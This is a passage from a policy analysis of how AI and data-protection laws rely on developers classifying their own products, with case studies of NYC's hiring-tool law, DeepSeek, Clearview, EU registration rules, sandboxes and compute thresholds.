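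Unaware and mistaken misclassification come mostly from incompetent firms. Strategic misclassification can come from a calculator, which breaks rules when it expects to gain, or from a political citizen, which breaks rules it disagrees with. WHOOP looks more like a political citizen, since it argued its case openly to the FDA and kept selling the feature. A calculator would have more reason to keep quiet.

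An authority that misjudges a firm can make things worse. Detailed advice on where the rules start to apply helps a calculating firm stay just outside them. A heavy fine for an honest mistake gives other small firms a reason to avoid the regulator, and some British firms already fear that asking the ICO a question will start an investigation. Real companies also don't always fit one type. The same firm can have a lawyer who calculates, a founder who thinks the law is silly and engineers who have never heard of it.

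### New York City's law on hiring tools

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) took effect in July 2023. It applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants or choose people for promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), they must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates that the tool will assess them. The law does not bind the tool's developer, so the Leeds firm would have no duties under it, but a recruitment agency that used the firm's CV tool to fill jobs in New York might.

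Software counts only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

Suppose an agency ranks applicants on a software score, their experience and an interview. If the weights are 40%, 30% and 30%, the software score counts most and the law applies. If the weights are equal, the law doesn't apply, provided that nobody uses the score to overrule people. But when applicants have similar experience and interview about equally well, the software score decides who comes first under either set of weights. The agency can therefore avoid the law by changing the weights, and an outsider would not see the change.

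For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers in the autumn of 2023 and looked for audits and notices that employers had posted under the law. They spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

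The researchers refused to call the others non-compliant. They give seven possible reasons for finding nothing:

- the employer uses no such tool
- it uses one but hasn't heard of the law
- it has decided that its tool is out of scope
- it is still looking for an auditor
- it has an audit and is keeping it private
- it notifies applicants by email or post
- it has posted the documents somewhere hard to find

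The students use the term "null compliance" for a situation in which an outsider can count the employers that comply openly but can't tell how many of the rest should have. They found published audits from 14 of 267 employers. That count could mean that every employer using a tool the law covers published an audit, if only those 14 used one, or that about one in ten did, if half of the 267 used one.

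Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Nobody could check these claims, and the employers that answered may differ from those that didn't. One company said it had stopped using covered tools for jobs in New York but used them elsewhere, which is a change of conduct rather than a misclassification. Another employer published a bias audit with a long disclaimer arguing that the law did not cover its tool.

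### Why an employer might hide an audit

The main drawback of complying may be what the audit contains. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the highest rate for any group. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination and can lead to an investigation. Local Law 144 doesn't forbid a low ratio, but it requires the employer to publish it, and rejected applicants can use it in court.

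Of the 386 ratios in the published audits, only nine were below 0.8. The tools may be that fair, but *Null Compliance* cites a companion study in which auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the 0.8 test. Several auditors in that study had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. *Null Compliance* also reports that one employer took down an audit that had shown ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

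The researchers argue that the fines are small next to this risk. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year by the researchers' calculation, while a discrimination case can cost much more. Their example supports this only weakly, because the company settled with the federal regulator for $365,000, less than that maximum. The argument still seems right in practice, because no employer was likely to pay the maximum while the city was hardly looking for violations, and the settlement figure leaves out lawyers' fees.

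An employer can also avoid the evidence by never commissioning an audit, which the researchers call deliberate ignorance. It falls between unaware and strategic misclassification because the firm doesn't know the answer but has chosen not to find out.

### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the first two years of enforcement and called the system "ineffective". Auditors called the city's 311 hotline to report problems with hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer.

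DCWP had received just two complaints about such tools, according to the local news site Hoodline (2026). Bad call routing is only part of the reason. Applicants mostly learn about a tool from the employer's notice, and an employer sends a notice only if it thinks the law applies. The people affected by a wrong classification are therefore the least likely to complain.

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, including some involving the auditor's independence and data quality. All 32 had already published an audit, so neither review covered firms that had wrongly placed themselves outside the law.

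DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources kept it to a mainly complaint-driven approach. That approach would produce little evidence either way. DCWP accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but Timko and Schmidt report that it refused to set up a process for finding violations beyond complaints, or to research why complaints were so rare. *Null Compliance* states that the law gives DCWP no proactive investigatory powers, but the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement and that DCWP rarely tried it.

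Six months earlier, in the *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), DCWP's commissioner at the time had told the city council that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and would continue with an "education-first approach". That approach is sensible for firms that don't know the law, but an employer that has read the rules closely and set its weights to fit them doesn't need more education.

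Enforcement may now be getting stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP's new commissioner, Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has more staff and money and made algorithmic decision-making an early focus. A bill introduced in the council would create an office within DCWP to handle complaints about AI. More complaints would help, but someone would still have to examine employers that nobody complains about.

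### Denying that the law applies at all

A New York employer accepts that the city can regulate it, but some companies tell a regulator that its law doesn't apply to them. By that argument they have no duties under the law, not even a duty to answer the regulator's questions.

On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, wrote to the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek, a chatbot that millions of people had just downloaded. It asked what personal data they collected, from what sources and on what legal ground, and where they stored it. The companies had 20 days to answer and replied within two. According to the Garante (2025), they declared that they did not operate in Italy and that European legislation did not apply to them. D'Ottavio reports in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing* that they also pointed out they had removed the app from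 the app stores.

The companies may have meant that they had no office or staff in Italy, which would be a natural meaning of "operate". But the GDPR also covers companies abroad that offer services to people in the EU. The Garante found that Italians could still reach the chatbot through its website, although DeepSeek was restricting new sign-ups because of cyber-attacks. It concluded that the companies were offering their service to people in Italy and needed a representative in the EU. The same day, it ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation.

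The Garante announced in a headline that it had blocked DeepSeek. The newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore later wrote that, with hindsight, the word "blocked" "sounds optimistic". An authority can do little to a company that has no staff or property in its country and doesn't recognise its orders, so k in the formula is close to zero. Others can also download DeepSeek's model, and an order against two companies doesn't affect copies that other people run.

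The American company Clearview AI collects photographs of faces from websites and social media, and sells access to a database that customers search by face. In May 2022 the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, fined it £7.5 million and ordered it to change its practices. Clearview appealed, arguing among other things that the ICO had no jurisdiction.

The tribunals had to separate two ways a firm can fall outside a law. Territorial scope concerns where the firm and the people affected are, and material scope concerns which activities the law covers. 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment* recounts that in October 2023 the first tribunal put Clearview inside the GDPR's territorial scope but outside its material scope. The tribunal thought the law did not cover work for Clearview's customers, which were foreign law enforcement and government agencies.

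The Upper Tribunal disagreed in October 2025. According to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), it held that Clearview's processing was related to monitoring the behaviour of UK residents, and that selling to foreign governments didn't take the company outside UK data protection law. It sent the case back to the first tribunal to decide the remaining issues. In December 2025 it gave Clearview permission to go to the Court of Appeal, and that was still the position in March 2026, when the law firm Ashfords described the case in *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026). Nearly four years after the fine, the tribunals had not ruled on whether Clearview had broken the law.

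Biometric Update's *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI, clarifies GDPR scope* reports that Clearview's top lawyer called the ICO's appeal "meritless". For two years the only ruling on the GDPR's scope in this case was in Clearview's favour, so the company's reading was at least arguable. That reading would also save it £7.5 million. The quality of a legal argument is poor evidence of the motive behind it, and even a company that eventually loses has delayed paying for years. The law firm DAC Beachcroft notes that Clearview has fought similar battles with regulators across the EU and in Australia.

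A Leeds founder who thinks Brexit put the firm beyond the AI Act also claims to be outside the rules, but by mistake. The claim is unlikely to lead to years in court, because authorities probably won't write to a firm of eight people.

### Coverage by risk

DeepSeek and Clearview handle the data of a great many people. A regulator that reached nearly every other firm in the market but missed these two would do very well by number of firms and worse by harm. Coverage by risk accounts for this difference by measuring the share of total expected harm that comes from developers whom a duty actually reaches.

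Take N developers. Let h be the harm to expect from a developer's product if no duty changes it, and let x be 1 if the duty reaches the developer and 0 if it doesn't. Then

coverage by risk = sum of (h × x) ÷ sum of h

Dividing both sums by N turns them into averages:

coverage by risk = mean(h × x) ÷ mean(h)

The covariance of h and x measures whether more harmful developers are more likely to be among those reached. Its definition is

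cov(h, x) = mean(h × x) − mean(h) × mean(x)

Rearranging this for mean(h × x) and substituting gives

coverage by risk = mean(x) + cov(h, x) ÷ mean(h)

The first term, mean(x), is the ordinary share of developers the duty reaches. The second term is a correction, which is negative if the duty tends to miss the more harmful developers.

Suppose there are 100 developers. Ninety would each cause 1 unit of harm, and the duty reaches 81 of them. The other ten would each cause 10 units, and the duty reaches four of them. The duty reaches 85% of developers overall. Let h be a developer's harm, and let x be 1 if the duty reaches that developer and 0 if it doesn't. The mean of h is (90 + 100) ÷ 100 = 1.9, and the mean of h × x is (81 + 40) ÷ 100 = 1.21. The covariance is 1.21 − 1.9 × 0.85 = −0.405, and dividing it by 1.9 gives a correction of about −0.21. Coverage by risk, the share of total harm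 that comes from developers the duty reaches, is therefore about 0.85 − 0.21 = 0.64, or 64%.

Coverage by risk depends on which 85 developers the duty reaches. It would be 92% if they included all ten of the harmful developers and 45% if they included none. In the original case, the duty misses 15 developers, and six of them account for 60 of the 69 units of harm that it fails to reach. Reaching one more of those six would cover more harm than reaching all nine of the others.

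The formula's result depends on which developers it includes. If it includes only those the law covers, it may leave out the provider of a general chatbot that ranks possible diseases for millions of people, because the provider never offered the chatbot for diagnosis. Coverage by risk could then look high only because legislators made the law's scope too narrow. The formula also counts each developer as either reached or not reached, although a duty may remove only part of the harm.

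### Do the rules miss the riskier developers?

Nobody seems to have measured the covariance between harm and reach for any AI law, which would require estimating both for the same developers. The available evidence points in different directions at different steps of the chain.

Awareness probably rises with risk, since the organisations in the ICO's survey that held data on the most people were also the most likely to know of the regulator. Large firms also have lawyers and cautious customers, so there is reason to expect a positive covariance. Regulators are more likely to notice large developers too. The Garante wrote to DeepSeek within days of its chatbot's worldwide success, whereas an authority would come across the Leeds firm only by chance. Large firms also have more to lose, with offices, property and a reputation in the countries concerned, so d, k and F are all higher for them.

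Developers of higher-risk systems may have the most reason to misclassify them. The maker of a spam filter gains nothing by misclassifying it under the AI Act, and an Article 6(3) exemption is valuable only because it removes expensive duties. In New York, the incentive also grows with the harm, because an employer with a biased tool has more to fear from publishing an audit than one with a fair tool. The published audits contain few low ratios, as one would expect if the worst tools were missing from them, though this isn't proof.

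Good legal advice doesn't guarantee compliance either, since a lawyer can help a company follow the rules or place itself outside them. The 391 employers in *Null Compliance* came mainly from a list of companies that had hired Cornell graduates, plus some of the country's top internship providers, so many of them can presumably afford good lawyers. Only 18 had posted an audit. Many of the others may use no covered tool or may not hire in New York, so the missing audits are again null compliance. But if good advice reliably led to open compliance, one might expect more than 18 employers to have posted audits.

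If the harm comes mostly from scale, the covariance is probably positive, because firms with millions of users are easy for regulators to find and most have something to lose. DeepSeek and Clearview are exceptions, since regulators found them easily but struggled to make them comply. If the harm comes mostly from a bad product in a sensitive use, a negative covariance seems more likely. The developer to worry about in that case is small or based abroad, and sells a tool that would do badly in an audit to customers who don't ask questions.

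Researchers could sample job applications instead of employers to estimate how much of the risk from hiring tools is covered by proper audits. An employer that screens 10,000 people a year would appear in the sample 100 times as often as one that screens 100. If each application carried about the same risk of harm, the share of sampled applications that went to employers with a proper audit would roughly match the share of risk covered. The researchers would still need information from inside the firms to find out which ones used a covered tool.

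## How regulators find wrong classifications, and what can replace self-classification

An authority can check a developer's classification only if it knows that the product exists, what it does and why the developer thinks a rule doesn't apply. Under the AI Act, how much of this information the authority can see depends on how the developer concluded that the rule doesn't apply.

| What the developer has concluded | What it must produce | What an authority can see without asking |
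|---|---|---|
| The system is high-risk | Technical documentation and a full register entry | Purpose, data used, operating logic, declaration of conformity |
| The system is in a listed use but exempt | A written assessment and a short register entry | Purpose and the exemption condition claimed |
| The system is not in a listed use, or is not an AI system | Nothing under these rules | Nothing |
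| The developer has never asked the question | Nothing | Nothing |

Suppose the Leeds firm wants to keep its ranking tool out of the high-risk class. If it claims the Article 6(3) exemption, it has to put its name and a description of the tool in an EU database. If it decides that the tool only helps agencies file documents and so isn't a recruitment system, it doesn't have to tell anyone. An inspector is much less likely to look into the second argument, even though it is much weaker in law.

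### How an authority reviews an exemption

According to the European Commission's *Annex VIII* page, the provider of an exempted system registers its name and contact details, those of anyone acting for it, the system's trade name and intended purpose, the exemption condition it claims, and whether the system is still on the market. The provider keeps the written assessment and hands it over only if a national authority asks for it.

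Systems for policing, migration and border control get less scrutiny. According to the European Commission's *Article 49* page, their providers register in a part of the database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. Officials with access can see that a provider has claimed an exemption, but not which condition it claimed.

The European Commission's *Article 80* page says that a market surveillance authority must review an exempted system when it has "sufficient reason" to think the system is in fact high-risk. The authority checks the system against the exemption's conditions and the Commission's guidelines. If the system doesn't meet them, the authority orders the provider to meet the high-risk requirements by a deadline. It also informs the Commission and the other member states if people use the system outside the authority's country. The provider has to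 correct every copy on the EU market. If it doesn't, the authority can restrict the product or have it withdrawn.

Under Article 80, a provider faces a fine if it misclassified its system to get around the requirements, or if it misses the deadline for correcting the problem. A provider that made an honest mistake and corrects it in time isn't fined under this article.

To fine a firm for its motive, the authority has to establish that motive, and the firm's written assessment is probably the best evidence. The two founders sell the same CV database, which lists the most relevant applicants first. If one of them wrote before launch that the software shows CVs in no particular order, an inspector who opens the product will find it hard to believe this was a misunderstanding. If the other described the ranking accurately and argued that ranking isn't evaluation, the assessment looks like an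 honest error, though a firm deliberately avoiding the rules could make the same argument with a good lawyer's help.

The procedure covers only systems whose providers have relied on Article 6(3). When a provider says that its system is outside the listed uses altogether, an authority has to come across the product first, and can then use only its general powers over products on sale.

Complaints are the obvious source of "sufficient reason," but job applicants may never learn that software scored them, because the duty to tell them applies to employers that use high-risk systems. If the provider has wrongly classified its tool as not high-risk, the applicants most entitled to complain won't know they have grounds to. New York's hiring law has the same gap.

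Nobody yet knows how well any of this works. The Digital Omnibus postponed Article 6 to December 2027 for listed uses, but it did not postpone the part of the Act that contains the registration duty. So on paper, providers have had to register their use of the exemption since August 2026, even though the exemption does not yet apply.

The EU's Omnibus gives the EU's AI Office sole charge of systems that run on a model made by the same company, and of AI inside the very largest online platforms and search engines, with exceptions such as regulated products and courts. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order a company to explain its system. They can act on their own initiative or on a complaint. If a national authority asks them to look into one of these systems, they have four months to say whether they will do so.

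The AI Office would usually supervise a general chatbot sold by the company that made the model, while national authorities continue to supervise the Leeds firm, which rents its model. The Commission estimated in its proposal that it would need 53 full-time staff for its new tasks, 15 of whom it could move from other work.

### What a fine can do to a small firm

The Act's standard fine for a provider is up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and for small and medium-sized firms the maximum is the lower of the two. The lower maximum gives a smaller firm that cares only about money less reason to comply.

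A company with 50 people and a turnover of €5 million can be fined at most €150,000, or 3% of its turnover. The appliedAI Institute for Europe cites €216,000 as the low estimate of first-year compliance costs for a company of that size, so the fine alone would not outweigh those costs even if the authority were certain to catch the firm. The firm's turnover would have to exceed €7.2 million (216,000 ÷ 0.03) for the maximum fine to be higher than the costs. With the odds assumed earlier, a one in 20 chance of examination and a one in two chance of rejection, the fine would have to exceed €8.6 million, but a firm with a turnover of €50 million can be fined at most €1.5 million.

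The power to order corrections matters more than the power to fine. A firm that loses a review has to comply even after paying the fine, so misclassifying only postpones the cost of compliance. The firm may also lose months of sales if the authority takes its only product off the market until it complies. This threat works on small firms, which seldom have a second product, but like a fine, it depends on someone checking how firms classify their products.

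The Act's list of duties whose breach carries the standard fine does not appear to include registering an exempted system, though national penalty laws can cover it. The Omnibus lets the AI Office fine companies under its supervision for breaking any applicable provision of the Act, including this one.

### The dispute over registering exempted systems

In November 2025 the European Commission tried to abolish this register entry. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the draft of the Omnibus, called registration of exempted systems a "disproportionate compliance burden" on the grounds that such systems pose no significant risk. Providers would still have had to write down their assessment and hand it over on request.

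That reasoning assumes that providers classify their exempted systems correctly, and the register is one of the few ways to notice when one hasn't. The Commission also had no detailed analysis of costs and benefits, since it regarded its amendments as technical and did no impact assessment. Its estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million were for the whole package. Filling in the entry can't cost much, since the firm has already had to work out every item for its own assessment. Firms might mind more that rivals, journalists and inspectors can read it.

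In January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor advised against dropping the duty (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). They warned that dropping it would tempt providers to claim exemptions unduly "to avoid public scrutiny". Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that they also worried that customers would lose a way to check a supplier's claims.

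Some members of the European Parliament tabled amendments to keep registration, according to a list compiled by the European Outdoor Group, a trade association. On 13 March the Council, which represents the member states' governments, put the duty back in a simplified form, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* confirms that the two institutions' provisional agreement included registration. The final law of July 2026 describes the register as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) says the Commission's attempt to remove the duty "did not survive the legislative process".

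The compromise removed two items from the entry: a short summary of the grounds for the exemption, and a list of the member states where the system is available. Mishcon de Reya reproduces the original wording. The change saves providers a little work but creates more for inspectors. With the summary, an official could have identified weak arguments from the entry alone. Now the entry for a CV tool may consist of a sentence about organising applications and the words "narrow procedural task", so the official has to write to each firm to learn more. Without the list, an official in Dublin can't use the entries to find the hiring tools on sale in Ireland.

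The lawmakers left an outdated reference in the rule for police and migration systems. It still requires providers to submit the list of member states, although that item no longer exists.

### Why a register can't show who is missing

A firm will file an entry only if it knows about the register, accepts that it belongs there and is willing to appear. The register can therefore help an authority find mistaken developers, whose entries may reveal their errors, and perhaps a few strategic ones. Unaware developers will not appear in it, so an authority that judges the market by its register will overestimate how well developers know the rules.

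American data brokers, companies that collect and sell information about people they have no direct dealings with, show how many companies self-classification may miss. Vermont, California, Texas and Oregon require brokers to register, but each broker first decides whether it meets the state's definition. In 2025 two privacy groups, the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, compared the four lists and found 291 companies that had registered in another state but not in California. The equivalent figures were 309 for Vermont, 475 for Oregon and 524 for Texas.

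Not all of these companies broke the law. The states define a broker differently, and some firms may hold no data on a particular state's residents. Nobody outside the firms can tell which explanation applies, as was the case with the New York employers that had posted no audit. The comparison also leaves out brokers that registered nowhere, because they are on none of the four lists.

The case of National Public Data, a background-check business in Florida, shows how a regulator can learn of an unregistered data broker. In 2024 the company suffered a data breach that exposed an enormous number of records, including Social Security numbers. California's privacy agency found that the company had registered 230 days late, and only after the agency's investigators had contacted it. The penalty is $200 a day, so the agency sought $46,000. The register had given no warning about the company before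 the breach. It was mainly useful afterwards, because the missing entry gave the agency a violation that was simple to prove.

An authority can estimate how many firms are missing if it has a second list from an independent source. Ecologists count fish in a lake this way. Suppose the EU database holds 200 hiring tools, exempt and high-risk together. Inspectors then ask a sample of recruitment agencies what software they use and find 90 tools that belong in the database, of which 27 are there. If the 27 are typical, 30% of all such tools have registered, and the total is about

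200 × 90 ÷ 27 ≈ 667

so some 467 are missing. The estimate is too low if well-known products are likelier both to register and to turn up in the agencies' answers, which seems probable.

The inspectors' 90 tools would also be more useful than the estimate, because the inspectors would know who makes the 63 that are missing from the database. The appliedAI Institute for Europe has already done something like this with what German startups publish about themselves. An authority could run the same search every year and write to firms whose websites describe a listed use but which aren't in the database. Most of these firms would never have heard of the Act, and some would have done nothing wrong, so the first letter should probably contain a question and a link, but no threat. The search would still miss tools that firms sell by word of mouth or deliberately describe vaguely.

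### Asking the authority first

An advance ruling lets a developer ask an authority to classify a product before it goes on sale, so someone with more experience and less stake in the result makes the decision.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" AI, roughly its counterpart to high-risk AI. A company has to review its own product first and can then ask the science ministry to confirm the result. The government also promised at least a year without fines, so companies have so far risked little by guessing their classification. There is no record yet of whether companies ask for confirmation.

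The US Food and Drug Administration has offered something similar for decades. Under section 513(g) of the device law, a company can ask how the agency would classify a product and which requirements apply, and the law gives the agency 60 days to reply. In the 2025 fiscal year the fee was $7,301, or half that for a small business, which the Lyon startup could afford. But the reply relies on the company's own description of the product and doesn't authorise anyone to sell it. A founder who leaves the ranked list of diseases out of the letter will get a reassuring answer that doesn't apply to the actual app.

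EU customs law has a stronger version of this. Importers have long had to classify their own products by assigning each one a code that determines the duty, but they can ask a national customs office for a ruling. The ruling binds customs authorities across the EU for three years, and the Commission publishes such rulings in a searchable database that other importers can consult. Importers also learned to apply in whichever country they expected to give them the code with the lowest duty, a practice officials call "BTI shopping" (BTI stands for binding tariff information).

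The AI Act gives developers no right to a binding answer. The Service Desk answers questions, and under the amended Act national authorities may give guidance and advice, particularly to small firms. Published, binding rulings would help with products like the CV database that gradually becomes a ranking tool. But they would take up the authorities' staff time, and a wrong ruling would protect a harmful product for as long as the ruling remained in force.

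Advance rulings help only developers who ask for them. Developers who don't know their classification is in question won't ask, and strategic ones prefer not to have the answer in writing. Some honest small firms would also stay away for fear of drawing attention to themselves.

### Sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox goes further than a letter. The developer and the authority agree on a plan, and the developer then builds and tests the product under supervision for a limited time before selling it. A firm that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the AI Act for what happens in the sandbox. The developer and the authority would normally discuss the product's classification at their first meeting.

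The Omnibus gives member states until 2 August 2027 to have a sandbox running, a year later than the original Act. The AI Office may also set up an EU-level sandbox, which the Commission expected, in its proposal, to happen from 2028. It must give small firms priority, but it is open only to the kinds of system the AI Office supervises. A startup qualifies if it built both the model and the product, so the Leeds firm, like most startups that rent a model, does not qualify.

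The best evidence on regulatory sandboxes comes from British finance. The FCA opened one in 2016. It received 146 applications for the first two groups of firms and accepted 50. *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) compared firms that had entered with similar ones that hadn't yet, and found that entry raised the capital a firm attracted over the next two years by about 15%. This suggests that investors value a regulator's attention, which is a reason for startups to apply. It doesn't show that the firms understood the rules better afterwards.

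Fifty firms is also very few. A sandbox gives close attention to founders who have heard of it, have time to apply, and write a good application. These founders are probably among the least likely to misclassify their products. A sandbox may do more for other firms indirectly, if the authority publishes what it decided and why.

### Letting the regulator choose

With designation, the law doesn't wait for a company to recognise itself. The regulator names the companies that have the heavier duties.

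Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the European Commission can designate a platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU as "very large". The platform must then assess and reduce the risks it poses to society. The Commission designated the first 19 services in April 2023. The procedure still begins with the company, because platforms publish their own user numbers, but the Commission can use other information if it doubts those numbers.

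The retailer Zalando contested its designation, arguing that only some of its visitors counted because it sells its own goods as well as other traders'. The EU's General Court dismissed the case in September 2025. Zalando couldn't show which of its more than 83 million users had seen the other traders' offers, so the Commission could count them all. The same rule would be useful in any law that relies on self-classification, because the company holds the information. If the company can't or won't produce it, the regulator can resolve the uncertainty against the company. Under the AI Act, uncertainty mostly favors the company, since a firm that isn't sure of its classification can file nothing and wait.

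The AI Act uses designation at the top of the market. The provider of a model that passes the systemic-risk threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and the Commission can also designate a model whose provider hasn't done so. This suits a market with a few dozen well-known companies. It would have identified a chatbot like DeepSeek's within weeks, though designating a foreign company doesn't make it pay a fine. Regulators can't use designation to find an eight-person firm with a bad hiring tool, because they have to know about a company before they can designate it.

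### Licensing

Licensing would make the developer prove its case before selling anything.

The FCA's regime for cryptoasset firms shows how much a licensing authority can stop. These firms have to register and show that they have controls against money laundering. In the year to March 2024, more than 87% of applications ended in withdrawal, rejection or refusal. If the firms had assessed their own controls, as most AI providers will under the Act, it's unlikely that 87% would have declared them inadequate. The figure doesn't separate out sound businesses that gave up along the way, and it leaves out exchanges abroad that took British customers without applying.

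Reviewing only high-risk AI might take fewer staff than opponents suggest. The appliedAI Institute for Europe found 142 high-risk startups among the 628 it studied. If each submitted one product twice a year, and an examiner spent two weeks on each submission, the work would take 568 weeks a year, or about 12 full-time examiners. These workloads are guesses, and the count leaves out established companies and everything from outside Germany. Waiting for approval would be a bigger problem than staffing, because a company of eight people that can't release an update for three months might go out of business before then.

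And unless every AI product needed a licence, the developer would still be the first to decide whether its own did.

### Checks by app stores and model hosts

Developers who never contact a regulator still upload apps to a store, publish models on a site like Hugging Face, or sign up for access to someone else's model. Questions asked at that point would reach developers who don't know the rules apply to them, which none of the methods above does reliably.

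App privacy labels are the closest precedent for self-classification. Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to declare what data their apps collect, and it shows the answers to users without verifying them. Google introduced similar labels in its app store in 2022.

Koch, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest*, ran 1,687 iPhone apps from the German store and recorded the data they sent over the internet. At least 276, or 16%, sent data that their privacy labels didn't declare. The true share is higher, because the researchers only opened each app and so missed any data it sends after someone signs in or types a message.

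The Mozilla Foundation got a much larger number in 2023, when it checked 40 of the most popular apps in Google's store and found discrepancies in nearly 80%. But Mozilla compared each label with the company's privacy policy, not with the app's behaviour, and Google fairly objected that such policies often cover all of a company's products. The two studies suggest that false labels are common and that nobody has a good figure for how common.

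For *Understanding Challenges for Developers to Create Accurate Privacy Nutrition Labels* (2022), Li, Reiman and colleagues watched 12 iPhone developers fill in the privacy label for one of their own apps. Developers misread the definitions, forgot about data collected by other companies' code, and declared too much as well as too little. These were mostly honest mistakes, made by people who had built the apps themselves and were filling in a form much shorter than the AI Act.

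An app store could classify apps better by asking developers factual questions. "Does this app rank job applicants?" is easier to answer than "Is this app high-risk?", and the store can check the answer against the app description it already has. Apple and Google would do this only if they wanted to or the law required it. They might then reject borderline apps to be safe, and a small developer has little chance of challenging either company.

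The reach of such a check would depend on the product. The Leeds firm sells its tool through its own website, so a check by app stores would miss it. But the firm rents a model, and the supplier could ask every new customer what the product will do. Suppliers currently have a reason to forbid high-risk uses in their terms instead, which is less helpful. On Hugging Face, where many owners don't declare a licence, a voluntary question about the AI Act would mostly go unanswered, and a compulsory one would get many careless answers.

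### Thresholds that anyone can count

A numerical threshold removes most of the judgement from classification. If a rule depends only on how much computation went into a model, the developer doesn't have to decide what a word like "evaluate" means.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 defines a frontier model as a foundation model, meaning a broadly trained general model, whose training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer whose yearly revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million is a "large frontier developer" and must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

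California's threshold of 10^26 training operations may already exclude some of the models it was meant to cover. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations to train. If he counted operations the way California's law does, those models are not frontier models under that law.

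The law probably still covers Anthropic, because a developer that has trained a single model above the line is a frontier developer, and Kaplan wrote "most", not "all". But some of the law's duties apply to each new model, such as publishing a report on it before release, and a model below the line doesn't trigger them however capable it is. A newer company that reached the same ability with less computation, and had never trained a model above the line, would have no duties under the law.

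A model can fall below a computation threshold without being less capable because developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same computation. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that needed 10^26 operations when lawmakers chose the threshold would need about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later. The wording also leaves a way around the threshold, since it covers training and modification but doesn't mention the computation used to run a large model to produce training data for a smaller one.

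Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend such numbers as a first filter because developers can estimate the figure before training and it exempts nearly everyone without legal analysis. They don't think it should decide by itself what a developer must do. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, doubts even the filter, because the relation between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. If other developers' models are similar, Kaplan's account supports Hooker's doubts about a fixed threshold, but it is weaker evidence against one that is revised often. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, though the legislature would have to enact them. The EU's threshold for its most capable models is ten times lower, at 10^25, and the Commission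 can also designate models below it.

Outsiders can't easily check the computation figure either. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the computation used to train Claude models have typically been too high. A regulator that relied on such estimates could put a model in the wrong class, and perhaps only the developer would know. Regulators can check user numbers and revenue against other sources, but a computation threshold still leaves developers to classify themselves, though the question they have to answer is easier.

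Regulators would not find the Leeds firm with any computation threshold. Fine-tuning its model took about 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer than California's threshold, and the harm its tool could do depends on how many applicants it ranks and how badly.
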